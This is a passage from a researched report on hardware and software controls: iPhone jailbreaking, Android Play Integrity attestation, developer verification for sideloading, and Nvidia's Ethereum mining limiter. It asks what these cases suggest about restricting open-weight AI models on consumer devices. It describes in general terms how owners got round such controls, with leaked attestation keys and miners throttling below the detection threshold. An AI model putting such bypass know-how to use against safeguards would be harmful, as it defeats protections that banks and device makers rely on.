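Jay Freeman, who ran Cydia, the main store for jailbroken phones, estimated in 2009 that four million people had installed it, equal to about 10% of all the iPhones and iPod Touches sold by then. In February 2013 the jailbreak for iOS 6 reached almost seven million devices in four days. In 2025 the security company Zimperium reported that about one in 2,500 of the Apple devices it monitored was jailbroken, or 0.04%. The two estimates are not comparable, since Zimperium's customers are mostly employers and people who jailbreak a phone often hide it from their employer's software. Still, Zimperium would have to be undercounting by a factor of about 250 for the rate to remain at 10%.

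Jailbreaking declined partly because fewer jailbreaks were available, and partly because Apple removed many of the reasons for wanting one. The first iPhone had no app store, and hackers built an installer for outside programs in 2007, a year before Apple opened the App Store. Jailbroken phones also had copy and paste, multitasking, a quick settings panel and home-screen widgets before Apple added its own versions. In April 2024, Apple began allowing emulators of old games consoles in the App Store.

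Jailbreaking also came to have drawbacks. It weakens the sandbox, so a malicious add-on can do more harm, and Apple may refuse to service the phone. Since March 2026, a central bank rule has required banks in Vietnam to block jailbroken phones from their apps, according to Soha's *Người Việt bẻ khóa iOS 26 thành công*. American owners have had a legal exemption for jailbreaking since 2010, but it does not require banks to serve them.

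### Rival app stores in Europe

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, gave iPhone owners part of what they had jailbroken their phones to get. Since iOS 17.4 was released in March 2024, Apple has had to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU. The first, AltStore PAL, opened that April. Developers who meet Apple's conditions can also offer apps on their own websites. Rival stores came to Japan in December 2025 under its new smartphone law.

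The lock itself did not change, and the phone still rejects any app without Apple's signature. Apple signs an app from a rival store only after checking it for malware and a few other faults, a process it calls notarisation. In June 2024 Apple refused to notarise UTM SE, a program that imitates a PC and can run other operating systems, so it could not appear in the rival European stores or in Apple's own. Apple reversed the decision within weeks, but the case showed that it could still block a program that users wanted. The Act also does not give owners access to the operating system itself. As Clubic points out, someone who wants a firewall for the whole phone, or modules that rewrite its interface, still needs a jailbreak.

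### Attackers who could pay

Apple says that there has never been a successful, widespread malware attack on the iPhone, and that the system-level attacks it sees come from commercial spyware aimed at very few people. Those attacks have continued through every hardware improvement. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the Israeli company NSO Group's Pegasus spyware was entering iPhones through crafted PDF files sent over iMessage, without the victim doing anything. The files exploited a flaw in a component called CoreGraphics. In September 2026 Apple fixed another flaw in CoreGraphics and said that attackers may have used it against specific people. Owners of the iPhone XS and XR waited four more weeks for the fix, iTnews reports.

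Some of this capability has since spread beyond its original buyers. In March 2026 Google's threat researchers described Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits for iOS 13 to 17.2.1. They had first seen parts of it used by a customer of a surveillance company, then on Ukrainian websites that a suspected Russian espionage group had compromised, and finally on fake finance sites run by criminals in China. Later that month they described a second kit, DarkSword, for iOS 18.4 to 18.7, and within days someone posted a version of it online. Only a few months earlier, attackers may have exploited three of the flaws it used in what Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.3 and iPadOS 26.3* calls "an extremely sophisticated attack against specific targeted individuals".

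The leak may also have helped owners jailbreak their iPhones. Dopamine 3.0, which includes an exploit called ClearSword, works up to iOS 18.7.1 and 26.0.1, the last versions before Apple fixed DarkSword's kernel flaws.

Lockdown Mode, an optional Apple setting for people who fear spyware, blocks most message attachments and some web features. Apple told TechCrunch in March 2026 that it knew of no successful spyware attack on a phone with the setting on. On 3 November Calif showed a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. The phone's user had to accept a malicious PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's short-range file transfer. Tamindir's *Kilit Modu Açık iPhone 18 Pro Jailbreak Edildi* notes that Apple does not list AirDrop among the features Lockdown Mode restricts. Appleosophy's *Can Lockdown Mode still protect your iPhone?* (2026) reports that the jailbreak remained after an update to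 iOS 27.2, but that it is unclear whether Calif could have installed it on a phone already running that version. Apple's statement can still be accurate, since this was a researcher's demonstration and needed the user's help.

Apple's lock has kept nearly all owners from running unapproved software on recent phones, but it has not kept out attackers who can spend millions on one target. Such an attacker needs an exploit that works for only a few days on a few phones, while an owner needs a published one that works on her model and version of iOS and that Apple hasn't yet blocked.

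### An approved app and an unapproved model

None of this prevents an iPhone from running an open-weight model. App Store apps such as PocketPal AI download a model's weights and run inference on the phone. A model with 4 billion parameters needs about 2 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and the iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB of memory, although iOS lets a single app use only part of it. Apple has signed the app, and the phone does not check the weights because they are data.

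Apple could remove these apps from its store or refuse to notarise them for alternative stores in Europe. Owners could then compile an open-source inference program and install it with a free Apple certificate, which they would have to renew every seven days. This would work only as long as Apple kept issuing certificates to people who used them this way.

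## Android attestation: phones that run anything but lose services

Apple decides which programs an iPhone will run, but many Android phones let the owner unlock the bootloader and install any operating system. Unlocking erases the owner's data, so that a thief can't read it by unlocking a stolen phone, and the phone then shows a warning whenever it starts. The owner can change everything else, including the parts of Android that isolate apps from one another. But an app can ask Google whether the phone is still in an approved state, and the company behind the app can refuse to serve a phone that isn't. Some PC games now have similar requirements, but the practice is older on phones and extends to banks, payment services and streaming.

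### One check, step by step

Google's current service for this is the Play Integrity API. Suppose that a customer opens her bank's app to send money:

1. The bank's server sends the app a random number. The app passes it to Google Play services, Google's own software on the phone.
2. The phone's secure hardware, an isolated part of the processor or a separate chip, creates a pair of keys and a certificate for them. The certificate records whether the bootloader is locked, which key signed the operating system and how recent its security updates are. The hardware signs it with its attestation key.
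3. The attestation key has a certificate too, which a higher key has signed, and the chain continues up to a root key that belongs to Google. A server tests each signature in the chain and looks for revoked certificates on a list that Google publishes.
4. Google's server returns a signed and encrypted verdict. It covers the phone, whether the app is the unmodified version from Google Play, and whether the user obtained it there.
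5. The app forwards the verdict to the bank's server, which checks that it contains the random number from step 1 and decides whether to send the money.

Since July 2023 Google has also offered a faster check, which reuses evidence stored on the phone and ties each verdict to a fingerprint of the request. The slower check collects fresh evidence each time, so the phone has less time to change before the payment.

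Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines three verdicts on the phone itself:

| Verdict | What the phone must show | Can an unlocked phone get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | It is a physical Android device whose hardware can attest | Yes |
| Device | Its bootloader is locked and it runs a certified system from its manufacturer | No |
| Strong | The same, with security updates from the last year | No |

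Play Integrity does not block anything by itself. Google suggests that a developer might ask for extra proof of identity on a suspect phone, or put players with such phones on a separate server. The makers of *Ingress*, a game played by walking around a city, use the check against bots and cheaters. According to Ingress' *Updating our Google Play Integrity API settings*, they chose to check for the basic verdict from February 2025, so an unlocked phone can still qualify.

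*I-HITL* (2026), a paper on keeping a human in control of automated actions, compares Android attestation with Apple's equivalent, App Attest, which covers less. Apple vouches that a request comes from the genuine app on a genuine Apple device, but not that the operating system is intact, so the service has to assume that nobody has jailbroken the phone. That assumption is fairly safe while so few current iPhones have a public jailbreak. Android's makers allow unlocking, so a bank has more reason to check whether the operating system is intact.

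### SafetyNet and the move to hardware evidence

Play Integrity replaced an earlier service, SafetyNet, which Google (2017) dates to March 2015. The exchange was much the same, but the evidence was weaker. Google's software searched the phone for signs of an unlocked bootloader, a replacement operating system or "rooting" (taking administrator control). According to *Vronicle* (2021), a paper on proving where videos come from, owners could get round SafetyNet because these checks ran in the operating system. Whoever controlled the system could control what the checks found. Google then added a version that used the phone's secure hardware.

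Google introduced Play Integrity in February 2022 to replace SafetyNet, which it shut down completely in January 2025. At first Play Integrity still relied partly on software evidence. In December 2024, Elliott (2024) announced in *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private* that every verdict on Android 13 and later would need hardware evidence. The change became compulsory in May 2025. Google said the new verdicts would be much harder to forge and up to 80% faster, and that its servers would collect about 90% less information from each phone.

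Google expected about 0.4% of device verdicts to change, because most phones with Android 13 already supplied hardware evidence. The few owners affected did notice the change. According to Android Authority, banking and payment apps had often required hardware evidence before, but other apps had not, so people with altered phones could still use some apps. After May 2025, every app that requested a verdict got the stricter kind.

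### How many apps ask, and how many check the answer

Few apps used SafetyNet at first. The security company NowSecure tested 3,000 apps from Google's store and found that fewer than 1% called it (*Less than 1% of apps we tested used the Google SafetyNet Attestation*, 2017). Netflix was among the first large services to rely on it. According to a May 2017 news report cited in *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021), Google had begun letting any developer hide an app in the store from phones that failed the check, as Netflix had.

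Few of the apps that asked used the answer properly. Ibrahim, Imran and Bianchi (2021), in *SafetyNOT*, examined 163,773 Android apps and found 62 that called SafetyNet while an automatic program tapped around in them for about ten seconds. This is a minimum, because the program could not log in and so missed apps that ask only afterwards. None of the 62 used SafetyNet entirely correctly:

- 32 judged the verdict on the phone, where an owner can alter the app so that it ignores a bad one.
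- 14 asked only the first time the app started, so an owner could alter the phone afterwards.
- 11 sent the verdict to a server that did not verify it fully.
- Two, a PayPal app and DigiLocker, the Indian government's document wallet, supplied no valid access key, so every request ended in an error.

The researchers tried to defeat the check in 19 apps that changed their behaviour after a bad verdict, and succeeded in 16, including ten restaurant apps that shared one faulty library.

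The largest study of the current system is by MacDonald and Herwig (2026), in *AttestLens*. They collected 125,421 apps in April 2025 and searched their code for either service. The last column of this table adds up their counts for Play Integrity:

| Type of app | Apps | Contain SafetyNet or Play Integrity | Contain Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million downloads | 69,312 | 13.3% | 9.3% |
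| Banking | 12,847 | 10.3% | 2.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Government | 814 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 9.1% | 2.0% |

The banking figure probably understates how often customers encounter Play Integrity. MacDonald and Herwig classed an app as a banking app if its internal name contained "bank", which includes many small apps and misses large banks whose apps use another name. They also counted apps rather than users, and apps with more downloads were more likely to use Play Integrity.

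However, finding the code in an app does not show that the app refuses anyone. In about a third of the apps with Play Integrity's code, that code appeared only in libraries from other companies, such as Google's login and anti-bot tools, so the developer may never have chosen it. Three-quarters of the banking apps with either service contained only SafetyNet, which no longer worked. The two authors infer that these apps either never depended on SafetyNet's result or keep working without one. Government apps, mostly from American agencies, were slow to change. Ninety still contained only SafetyNet, and nine had moved to Play Integrity.

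An owner with an altered phone keeps most apps but may lose a few that are hard to replace. PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) lists banking apps, the social network X and Microsoft's login app, Authenticator, among the apps that have had problems on unofficial operating systems.

Google says that apps with Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. Elliott's announcement does not explain how Google measured this, and apps that use Play Integrity differ from other apps in ways that would affect the result. Among the banking apps in MacDonald and Herwig's study, 86% of those that used Play Integrity also checked for rooting by other means, compared with 52% of the rest. Some of the 80% difference may be due to those other protections, or to differences between the companies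 that add such protections and those that don't.

### Imitation and leaked keys

Some owners want to alter their phones and still use their bank's app, and fraudsters want to run many fake phones at once. Both groups try to make unapproved devices look approved. Under SafetyNet, they hid the alterations from Google's software. Once Google began to ask for hardware evidence, they made altered phones identify themselves as older models that could not provide it, so that Google would fall back on software evidence. This no longer works for phones that report Android 13 or later.

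The remaining way to forge the evidence is to use a real attestation key from another phone. Manufacturers used to load these keys in the factory, and some have leaked because a company handled them carelessly or someone extracted them from a device. Such a key lets an altered phone pass as a locked, approved one.

Android's rules made these leaks harder to deal with. They require manufacturers to put the same key in many phones, and suggest at least 100,000, so that a key can't identify one person's phone. If Google revokes a leaked key, every phone that shares it and can't securely receive a new key fails the check, including those of honest owners.

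Google publishes its policy on leaked keys in *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*. It finds these keys by analysing attestation data, watching social media and other public sites, and taking reports from researchers. It typically revokes them within several days, but sometimes takes longer, depending partly on how many phones the revocation would affect.

A key posted publicly may therefore work for only a few days or weeks, while one kept within a small group can last until Google notices it. There seems to be no published measurement of how long that takes. AACS LA had the same trouble when people found Blu-ray keys and kept them private. Google has an advantage over AACS LA because its own servers receive the requests and can detect when a key is suddenly used to attest an unusual number of phones.

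Google is replacing factory-installed attestation keys with remote provisioning, in which the phone's hardware generates a key and Google's server issues a short-lived certificate for it. Phones that launch with Android 16 can use only this method. Because the factory has no secret attestation key to lose, an attacker would have to break into the secure hardware of a particular phone, and Google could then revoke that phone's key without affecting anyone else.

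Older phones with factory keys cannot switch to remotely issued ones. Since April 2026, all remotely issued keys have led to a new Google root key, while factory keys still lead to the old one, so a bank can tell them apart. It could refuse factory keys, but that would turn away every customer with one of these older phones. Leaked factory keys will probably keep some value until those phones are no longer used.

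### Secure phones that fail and outdated phones that pass

GrapheneOS is a version of Android with extra security protections that an independent project makes for Google's Pixel phones. Users can relock the bootloader after installing it, and the phone then checks at every start that nobody has altered the system. LWN's *Graphene OS* notes that GrapheneOS can pass Android's test of the secure start-up sequence, but it cannot earn the device verdict because it is not an official build.

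The device verdict has no limit on how old a phone's security updates may be. When Google added a one-year limit to the strong verdict, it estimated that about 14.5% fewer responses would qualify. Phones that lost the strong verdict because of this limit could still earn the device verdict, so an app that asks only for the device verdict accepts them but rejects an up-to-date phone with GrapheneOS.

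GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* recommends that apps bypass Play Integrity and read the hardware's certificate themselves. The certificate identifies the key that signed the operating system, and GrapheneOS publishes the fingerprints of its own keys for each Pixel model it supports. A bank could accept those fingerprints as well as certified systems, and could set its own limit on old updates. It would need nothing from Google except the list of revoked keys. GrapheneOS acknowledges that people can use leaked keys to fake this evidence too. It proposes that a service also record each customer's phone when it first connects, so that a key stolen from another phone would not match.

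Google argues that a certified phone has passed hundreds of compatibility tests, follows Android's security model and came with Google's malware scanner. It says it cannot give assurances about the security or privacy of any other system. It recommends that apps have a fallback for customers whose phones lack the strong verdict, since many of them just have an older phone. It also lets any developer read the hardware certificate directly, as GrapheneOS wants.

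GrapheneOS is right that the device verdict shows that Google has approved the system, not that the system is secure. It also says that apps which exclude it are "enforcing Google's business interests rather than security", but the technical evidence cannot establish anyone's motives. A bank needs some list of approved systems, because a fraudster could write his own system, sign it and lock the bootloader. Google supplies a ready-made list, and a bank that wanted to add GrapheneOS would have to write and maintain its own checks for what is probably a small number of customers.

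European companies have proposed Unified Attestation, a rival to Google's service. In March 2026, GrapheneOS asked app developers to reject it too, arguing that companies that sell phones should not decide which operating systems may run apps.

### The web proposal that Google withdrew

In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have brought attestation to websites. A website could have asked for a signed statement about the visitor's device and browser before serving the page. *Google’s “Web Integrity” Android API could kill “alternative” media clients* (technologygyan360, 2023) quotes the aim as letting servers judge whether a device was authentic and gave an "honest representation of the software stack". Google presented the proposal as a way to fight fraud. Critics saw it as DRM for websites, according to a report quoted in *Google Abandons Web Environment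 Integrity API* (2023).

That November, Google (2023) announced that the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal. It planned a narrower experiment for Android that would let companies supplying video or audio to other people's apps check the app and phone playing it. Apple had already shipped a similar scheme, Private Access Tokens, in Safari with much less protest. According to the report on Google's retreat, Apple's version was less worrying because far fewer people use Safari than Chrome.

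Google's market share probably also explains why Play Integrity went ahead while the web proposal failed. On Android, Google could add the check to its own software and let developers adopt it one at a time. No one owns the web, and websites that required the signed statement would have shut out browsers whose makers refused to take part.

### Registering every app's developer

Google's next restriction applies to "sideloading", which means installing apps from outside its store. For most of Android's history, owners could sideload apps from any developer. The new rules require developers to verify their identity with Google and register their apps, even if they never use its store. The first stage, which covered only participating app stores, took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are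 officially here*).

The rule will start rolling out worldwide in January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source, with a side door* (2026). It will apply first to seven distributors, including Google, Samsung and Xiaomi, and expand over several months to every source of apps. Google says registered apps account for over 99% of Android installations. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing identification.

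Owners can still install an unregistered app, but they first have to switch on Android's developer settings, allow unverified developers, and confirm that nobody is pressuring them. Then they have to wait 24 hours, according to *Google Rolling Out Android Sideloading Restrictions Globally In January 2027*. The delay is meant to disrupt scams in which a caller talks the victim through installing a malicious app, since the caller would have trouble keeping someone on the phone for a day.

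Google's main evidence, given in *Android developer verification*, is that it found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than in its own store. That is a good reason to worry about sideloading, but it does not show how much registration will help, since criminals may use stolen or hired identities. Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans* reported that opponents had gathered more than 318,500 signatures on a petition. Opponents also pointed out that the route for unregistered apps runs through Google Play services, so Google could restrict or remove it without updating Android or asking owners.

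### Programs that work offline

A bank or a console maker can refuse an altered device because the company runs the service the customer wants. The owner of an unlocked phone that has an open-weight model and a program to run it needs no outside service to use the model, so nobody can require the phone to pass attestation.

The developer could have the program check the verdict itself, but that check would run on a phone the owner controls. More than half of the apps in the 2021 SafetyNet study worked that way, and the researchers had little trouble bypassing such checks. If the program were open source, the owner could delete the check and recompile it. A website that distributes models could serve only approved phones, but one person with an approved phone could download the file and share it.

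Developer verification reaches further, because it also applies to programs that never go online. If Google cancelled the registration of a developer whose app runs open models, new users with certified phones would have to go through the 24-hour procedure to install it. If Google removed that procedure too, those users would need a phone with an unlocked bootloader and an operating system outside Google's rules, and would risk losing their banking app. Attestation would then discourage people from escaping the installation rule, even though it could not stop the model from running. Someone could avoid this choice by keeping a second, approved phone for banking.

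## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

Attestation cannot restrict an owner who needs nothing from a server. In February 2021 Nvidia, the largest maker of graphics cards, introduced a control that worked inside the customer's machine. Its new gaming card ran any program, but slowed to about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. This is the closest precedent for restricting AI models on home computers, because a chip maker tried to stop one kind of computation on hardware that it otherwise left unrestricted.

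### The shortage

Until September 2022, Ethereum paid people called miners to secure its record of transactions by solving computational puzzles, which they did mostly on graphics cards. Smith and Cutress (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* that the owner of an RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card, could earn about $15 a day from mining. Miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, and shops ran out.

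In the first quarter of 2021, cards with list prices of $649 or more sold for $1,358 on average, according to market figures in Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*. The article estimated that miners bought about 14.2 million cards between late 2020 and March 2022. That figure is their spending divided by the average price of a card in 2021, so it assumes miners paid that price on average.

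The shortage did Nvidia no immediate harm, since it made money on a card whoever bought it. But gamers were its long-term customers, and after the previous mining boom collapsed, miners had sold so many used cards that sales of new ones suffered. On 18 February 2021 Nvidia announced that the RTX 3060, a $329 card due a week later, would limit Ethereum mining. It also announced a separate product line for miners, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), which could not drive a screen.

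### Why Ethereum mining was recognisable

A miner makes guesses until one gives an acceptable result. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, describes the steps:

1. The card hashes a summary of the new block of transactions together with a guess, which gives 128 bytes.
2. Those bytes determine a position in a table of about 4 GB that the card keeps in its memory. The card reads the data there and mixes it with the 128 bytes.
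3. The mixture determines the next position, and the card repeats the reading and mixing 64 times.
4. The card shortens the final mixture to 32 bytes. If the result, read as a number, is no higher than a threshold set by the network, the guess wins. Otherwise the card tries another.

A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes a second. If each read takes 128 bytes, a guess reads 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a mining card from later in 2021, makes about 164 million guesses a second and so reads about 1,340 GB a second. Its memory can supply at most 1,493 GB a second. Mining therefore uses about 90% of the memory's bandwidth for hours, in small reads scattered over one large table, which few other programs on a gaming PC do.

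Miners couldn't disguise the calculation by changing it, because other computers on the network check every winning guess and reject any worked out differently. But miners could choose how fast to mine and what else the card did at the same time, and the partial bypasses relied on those choices.

Nvidia said only that its drivers detected "specific attributes" of the Ethereum algorithm (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*), and it does not seem to have published what they were. In March 2021, Notebookcheck's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate limiter allegedly hacked* reported that miners had got 45 million hashes a second from an RTX 3060, then added that they were mining a different coin, Conflux. The card's rate for Ethereum was still about 25 million, which suggests that the detector was narrow.

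### Three parts that had to agree

On the day of the announcement, Smith and Cutress doubted that the limit would last. If it was in the driver, the program through which Windows or Linux controls the card, miners would need to hack only one driver, which everyone could then use. Bryan Del Rizzo of Nvidia replied that it was "not just a driver thing". He said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

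The handshake relied on code signing. The card accepted only firmware and drivers signed by Nvidia, so a miner could not delete the detector from a driver and load the result. Using an older driver did not work either, because every driver that supported the RTX 3060 contained the limit. Nvidia did not limit cards it had already sold, whose owners could have kept their old drivers.

On launch day, Sandhu (2021) measured 22 million hashes a second on an RTX 3060 and 51 million on the next model up, which had no limit (*Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Gaming OC 12GB*). Without the limiter, the RTX 3060 could reach about 45 million, or 50 million after tuning. The table shows what happened over the next 20 months.

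| Date | Event | Ethereum speed, compared with an unlimited card |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale | About half |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a driver without the full limiter | Full, on some Windows PCs |
| May 2021 | Nvidia revises the limiter and adds it to other new cards | About half |
| August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner gets round part of it | About 70% |
| October 2021 | The program T-Rex mines two coins at once | About 30%, with the rest of the card on another coin |
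| May 2022 | NiceHash gets round it completely on most cards | Full, or 90% on the newest variant |
| October 2022 | Nvidia removes the limiter | Full |

### Nvidia's own driver

Nvidia itself caused the first break after 19 days, when it released a test driver for developers that included internal code for turning the limiter off. Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that cards accepted the driver because it was a genuine, signed Nvidia driver. It had no expiry date, so people who had copied it could keep using it even if Nvidia removed it from its own site. People have defeated Secure Boot in the same way, using legitimately signed files.

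The damage was limited because the driver worked only on Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux. A separate check on the width of the card's connection to the PC also still worked. It would have caught some mining machines, because miners often attach many cards to one PC through narrow connections.

In May Nvidia began shipping RTX 3060 cards with a revised limiter. These cards required a newer driver, according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*, so the leaked driver was presumably useless on them. Nvidia also put the limiter in newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. These models had first been sold without it, so the new cards' boxes carried the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. The RTX 3090 never had the limiter.

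### Mining below the threshold

In August 2021 a new version of NBMiner restored mining to about 70% of full speed without removing the limiter. Liu (2021) reported in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* that an RTX 3060 Ti reached about 41 million hashes a second, compared with 60 million at full speed. The program worked on Windows and Linux with Nvidia's latest drivers at the time.

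According to the developer's notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *NBMiner v39.0*, users could set a target speed. A higher target gave more hashes but made the card more likely to lock and run much more slowly. The developer found that a target of 68% was stable on most machines. The program apparently kept mining just below the level at which the detector reacted.

If a miner sets a card capable of 60 million hashes a second to run at 80%, or 48 million, and the lock holds it to 30 million half of the time, the card averages 39 million. That is less than the 41 million it would get at a setting of 68%. The limiter had become a cap on speed that miners could find by trial and error on their own cards.

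In October, T-Rex instead split the card's mining capacity, giving about 30% to Ethereum and about 70% to another coin, such as Ravencoin, according to HotHardware's *Crypto Miners Found A Clever Workaround To NVIDIA's GeForce Hashrate Limiter*. The whole card earned money, but too little of its work was Ethereum mining to trigger the lock. The card had to hold both coins' tables in memory, which required at least 8 GB on Linux and 10 GB on Windows.

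A more sensitive detector would have been more likely to slow a customer's physics simulation or video software by mistake. Nvidia still tightened the limiter through driver updates, and by February 2022 newer drivers had brought an RTX 3080 Ti back down to around 60 million hashes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Utility Supposedly Restores Full Mining Performance on Nvidia GPUs*. 2Miners, a service for miners, estimated that the card could reach about 116 million.

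### A false tool and a real one

That Tom's Hardware article was about a program advertised as unlocking full speed by rewriting the card's firmware and installing modified drivers. Tom's Hardware was sceptical because Nvidia protected both, and on 23 February it warned that the installer appeared to infect part of Windows. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's RTX 30-series ethereum mining limiter might've just gone up in smoke* confirmed that the tool installed malware and did not unlock the card. Miners were attractive targets because some kept cryptocurrency on the same PC.

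TechSpot reported that hackers who broke into Nvidia the same month also claimed to have a way around the limiter and threatened to publish it. They apparently never published it.

On 7 May 2022 the mining marketplace NiceHash announced the first full bypass of the limit. According to Mann (2022), in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, it worked only on Windows and on every variant except the latest, LHRv3. NiceHash did not explain its method, presumably to make the bypass harder for Nvidia to block. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* cited an outside test in which an RTX 3080 Ti reached 117 million hashes a second, up from between 85 and 88 million, although some owners of other cards saw no improvement. A user of a miners' forum, in the thread *Lhr unlock miners*, soon listed four more programs with full bypasses.

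Only two desktop cards, the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB version of the RTX 3080, had the LHRv3 variant. Within weeks, miners had those cards running at about 90% of their full mining speed, as Tom's Hardware reported in *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

Nvidia's next drivers blocked the bypass, and NBMiner's developer told users not to install them, according to release notes on NewReleases. Since a driver update could block it, at least part of the weakness was probably in software. Miners can skip driver updates much more easily than gamers, who need them for new games. Nvidia could have made future cards refuse the older drivers, as it seems to have done in May 2021, but it had no way to force an update on cards already in use.

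Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, and about a month later Nvidia released a driver without the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested the driver by mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller coin with a nearly identical algorithm. An RTX 3080 Ti went from 75 to 103 million hashes a second, but mining the coin still lost money.

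### What it did for gamers

The limiter reduced Ethereum mining on most new cards for about 14 months, from February 2021 until the NiceHash announcement. It is much harder to tell whether gamers got more cards as a result.

By the quarter that ended in January 2022, nearly all the desktop gaming cards of that generation that Nvidia shipped had the limiter. Yet Nvidia said in its *NVDA Q4 2022 Earnings Call* that availability in shops was still low. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said it had "limited visibility" into how far mining affected demand, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia's Q4 FY22 results drive ahead*. She had earlier told investors that the cards with the limiter were an effective way to get supply to gamers, ForkLog reported in *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining*. But Nvidia does not seem to have published any figures on who bought them.

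Halving the mining speed was not enough to deter miners, as a rough calculation shows. Smith estimated that an unlimited RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit in March 2021, so at its list price of $329 it would have paid for itself in 66 days. At half speed, the daily profit would have been somewhat under $2.50, because the card still used electricity, and it would have taken four and a half months or a little longer to pay for itself. That was worse but still attractive, as long as the price of Ethereum held up. A limiter like this reduces what miners will pay for a card, but in early 2021 they could afford to pay a lot.

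Card prices fell when mining became less profitable, while the limiter was still partly working. An index of card prices dropped from $760 on 5 December 2021 to $453 on 17 April 2022, according to The Block's *A look at the trends driving down GPU prices* (2022). An analyst quoted there attributed the fall to weaker demand from miners, whose revenue had been declining since November. Fortune (2022) reported that prices fell by another 15% on average in May, although they should have risen when NiceHash removed the limiter if it had been an important restraint on them.

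This test is imperfect because the price of Ethereum was collapsing at the same time, which might have hidden a modest effect. Comparing resale prices for limited and unlimited versions of the same card would be a better test, but no published study seems to have done so. The evidence is consistent with a small benefit to gamers or none, and it shows that the limiter did not end the shortage.

### The separate mining cards

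The CMP line was meant to attract the miners whom the limiter put off. It sold well for a few months. In its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, Nvidia reported CMP revenue of $155 million, $266 million, $105 million and $24 million over the four quarters to January 2022, a total of $550 million. Nvidia described the next quarter's sales as "nominal" in its *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*. If miners did spend $15 billion on graphics cards in the boom, CMP cards accounted for less than 4% of that.

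Nvidia's CMP cards, made only for mining, were poor value. The CMP 90HX computed 86 million hashes a second and drew 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 without the mining limit computed 98 million at 224 watts. Smith and Cutress thought the 90HX would make sense at around $600, but Xing cites market prices of $1,400 to $1,700. Miners also liked to sell used cards to gamers, who had no use for a card that could not drive a screen.

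Nvidia had restricted these cards too. The CMP 170HX uses the same basic chip design as the A100, a data-centre processor for AI, but it ran ordinary arithmetic very slowly. Hobbyists found that the slowdown affected the fused multiply-add, an instruction that AI programs use constantly to multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. Xing tested a version of the programs that multiplied and added separately, and the card's speed at standard 32-bit arithmetic rose more than fifteenfold. Some language models ran more than three times as fast.

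The gain was smaller for the models because memory, rather than arithmetic, often limits their speed, and the 170HX has very fast memory. However, the card has only 8 GB of memory and a slow connection to the PC, and software cannot change either. On this card the restriction did apply to AI work, but owners avoided much of it by writing the same calculations differently.

### Firmware that only Nvidia can sign

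Nvidia has had more success with signatures. Volunteers write Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia's cards. Starting with the GeForce GTX 900 series in 2014, some controllers inside Nvidia's chips, including the one that changes the card's clock speed, accepted only firmware that Nvidia had signed. Nvidia eventually gave the volunteers signed firmware for drawing graphics but not for changing the clock speed, so under Nouveau the cards stayed at their low starting speed.

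This lasted for years, and it ended for newer cards only when Nvidia supplied the firmware Nouveau needed. Nvidia cards since 2018 have a management processor that runs a large signed firmware file, and in May 2022 Nvidia published open-source driver code that uses this firmware. Nouveau added support for the same firmware in a Linux release of January 2024, which let it run those cards at full speed. Cards from 2014 to 2017 still lacked an equivalent.

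The miners' partial bypasses would not have worked against the chip's signature check, because that check did not depend on identifying what a program was doing. The limiter used signed firmware, which those bypasses did not change.

Nouveau's users also had less incentive than the miners to defeat Nvidia's restrictions, because hardly anyone stood to make money from a faster Nouveau and an owner who wanted full speed could install Nvidia's own driver for free. It is therefore unclear how long the signatures would have lasted against people as motivated as the miners. In 2023 hobbyists did publish tools for loading altered firmware settings onto some older cards, mainly to raise their power limits.

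### Features reserved for dearer cards

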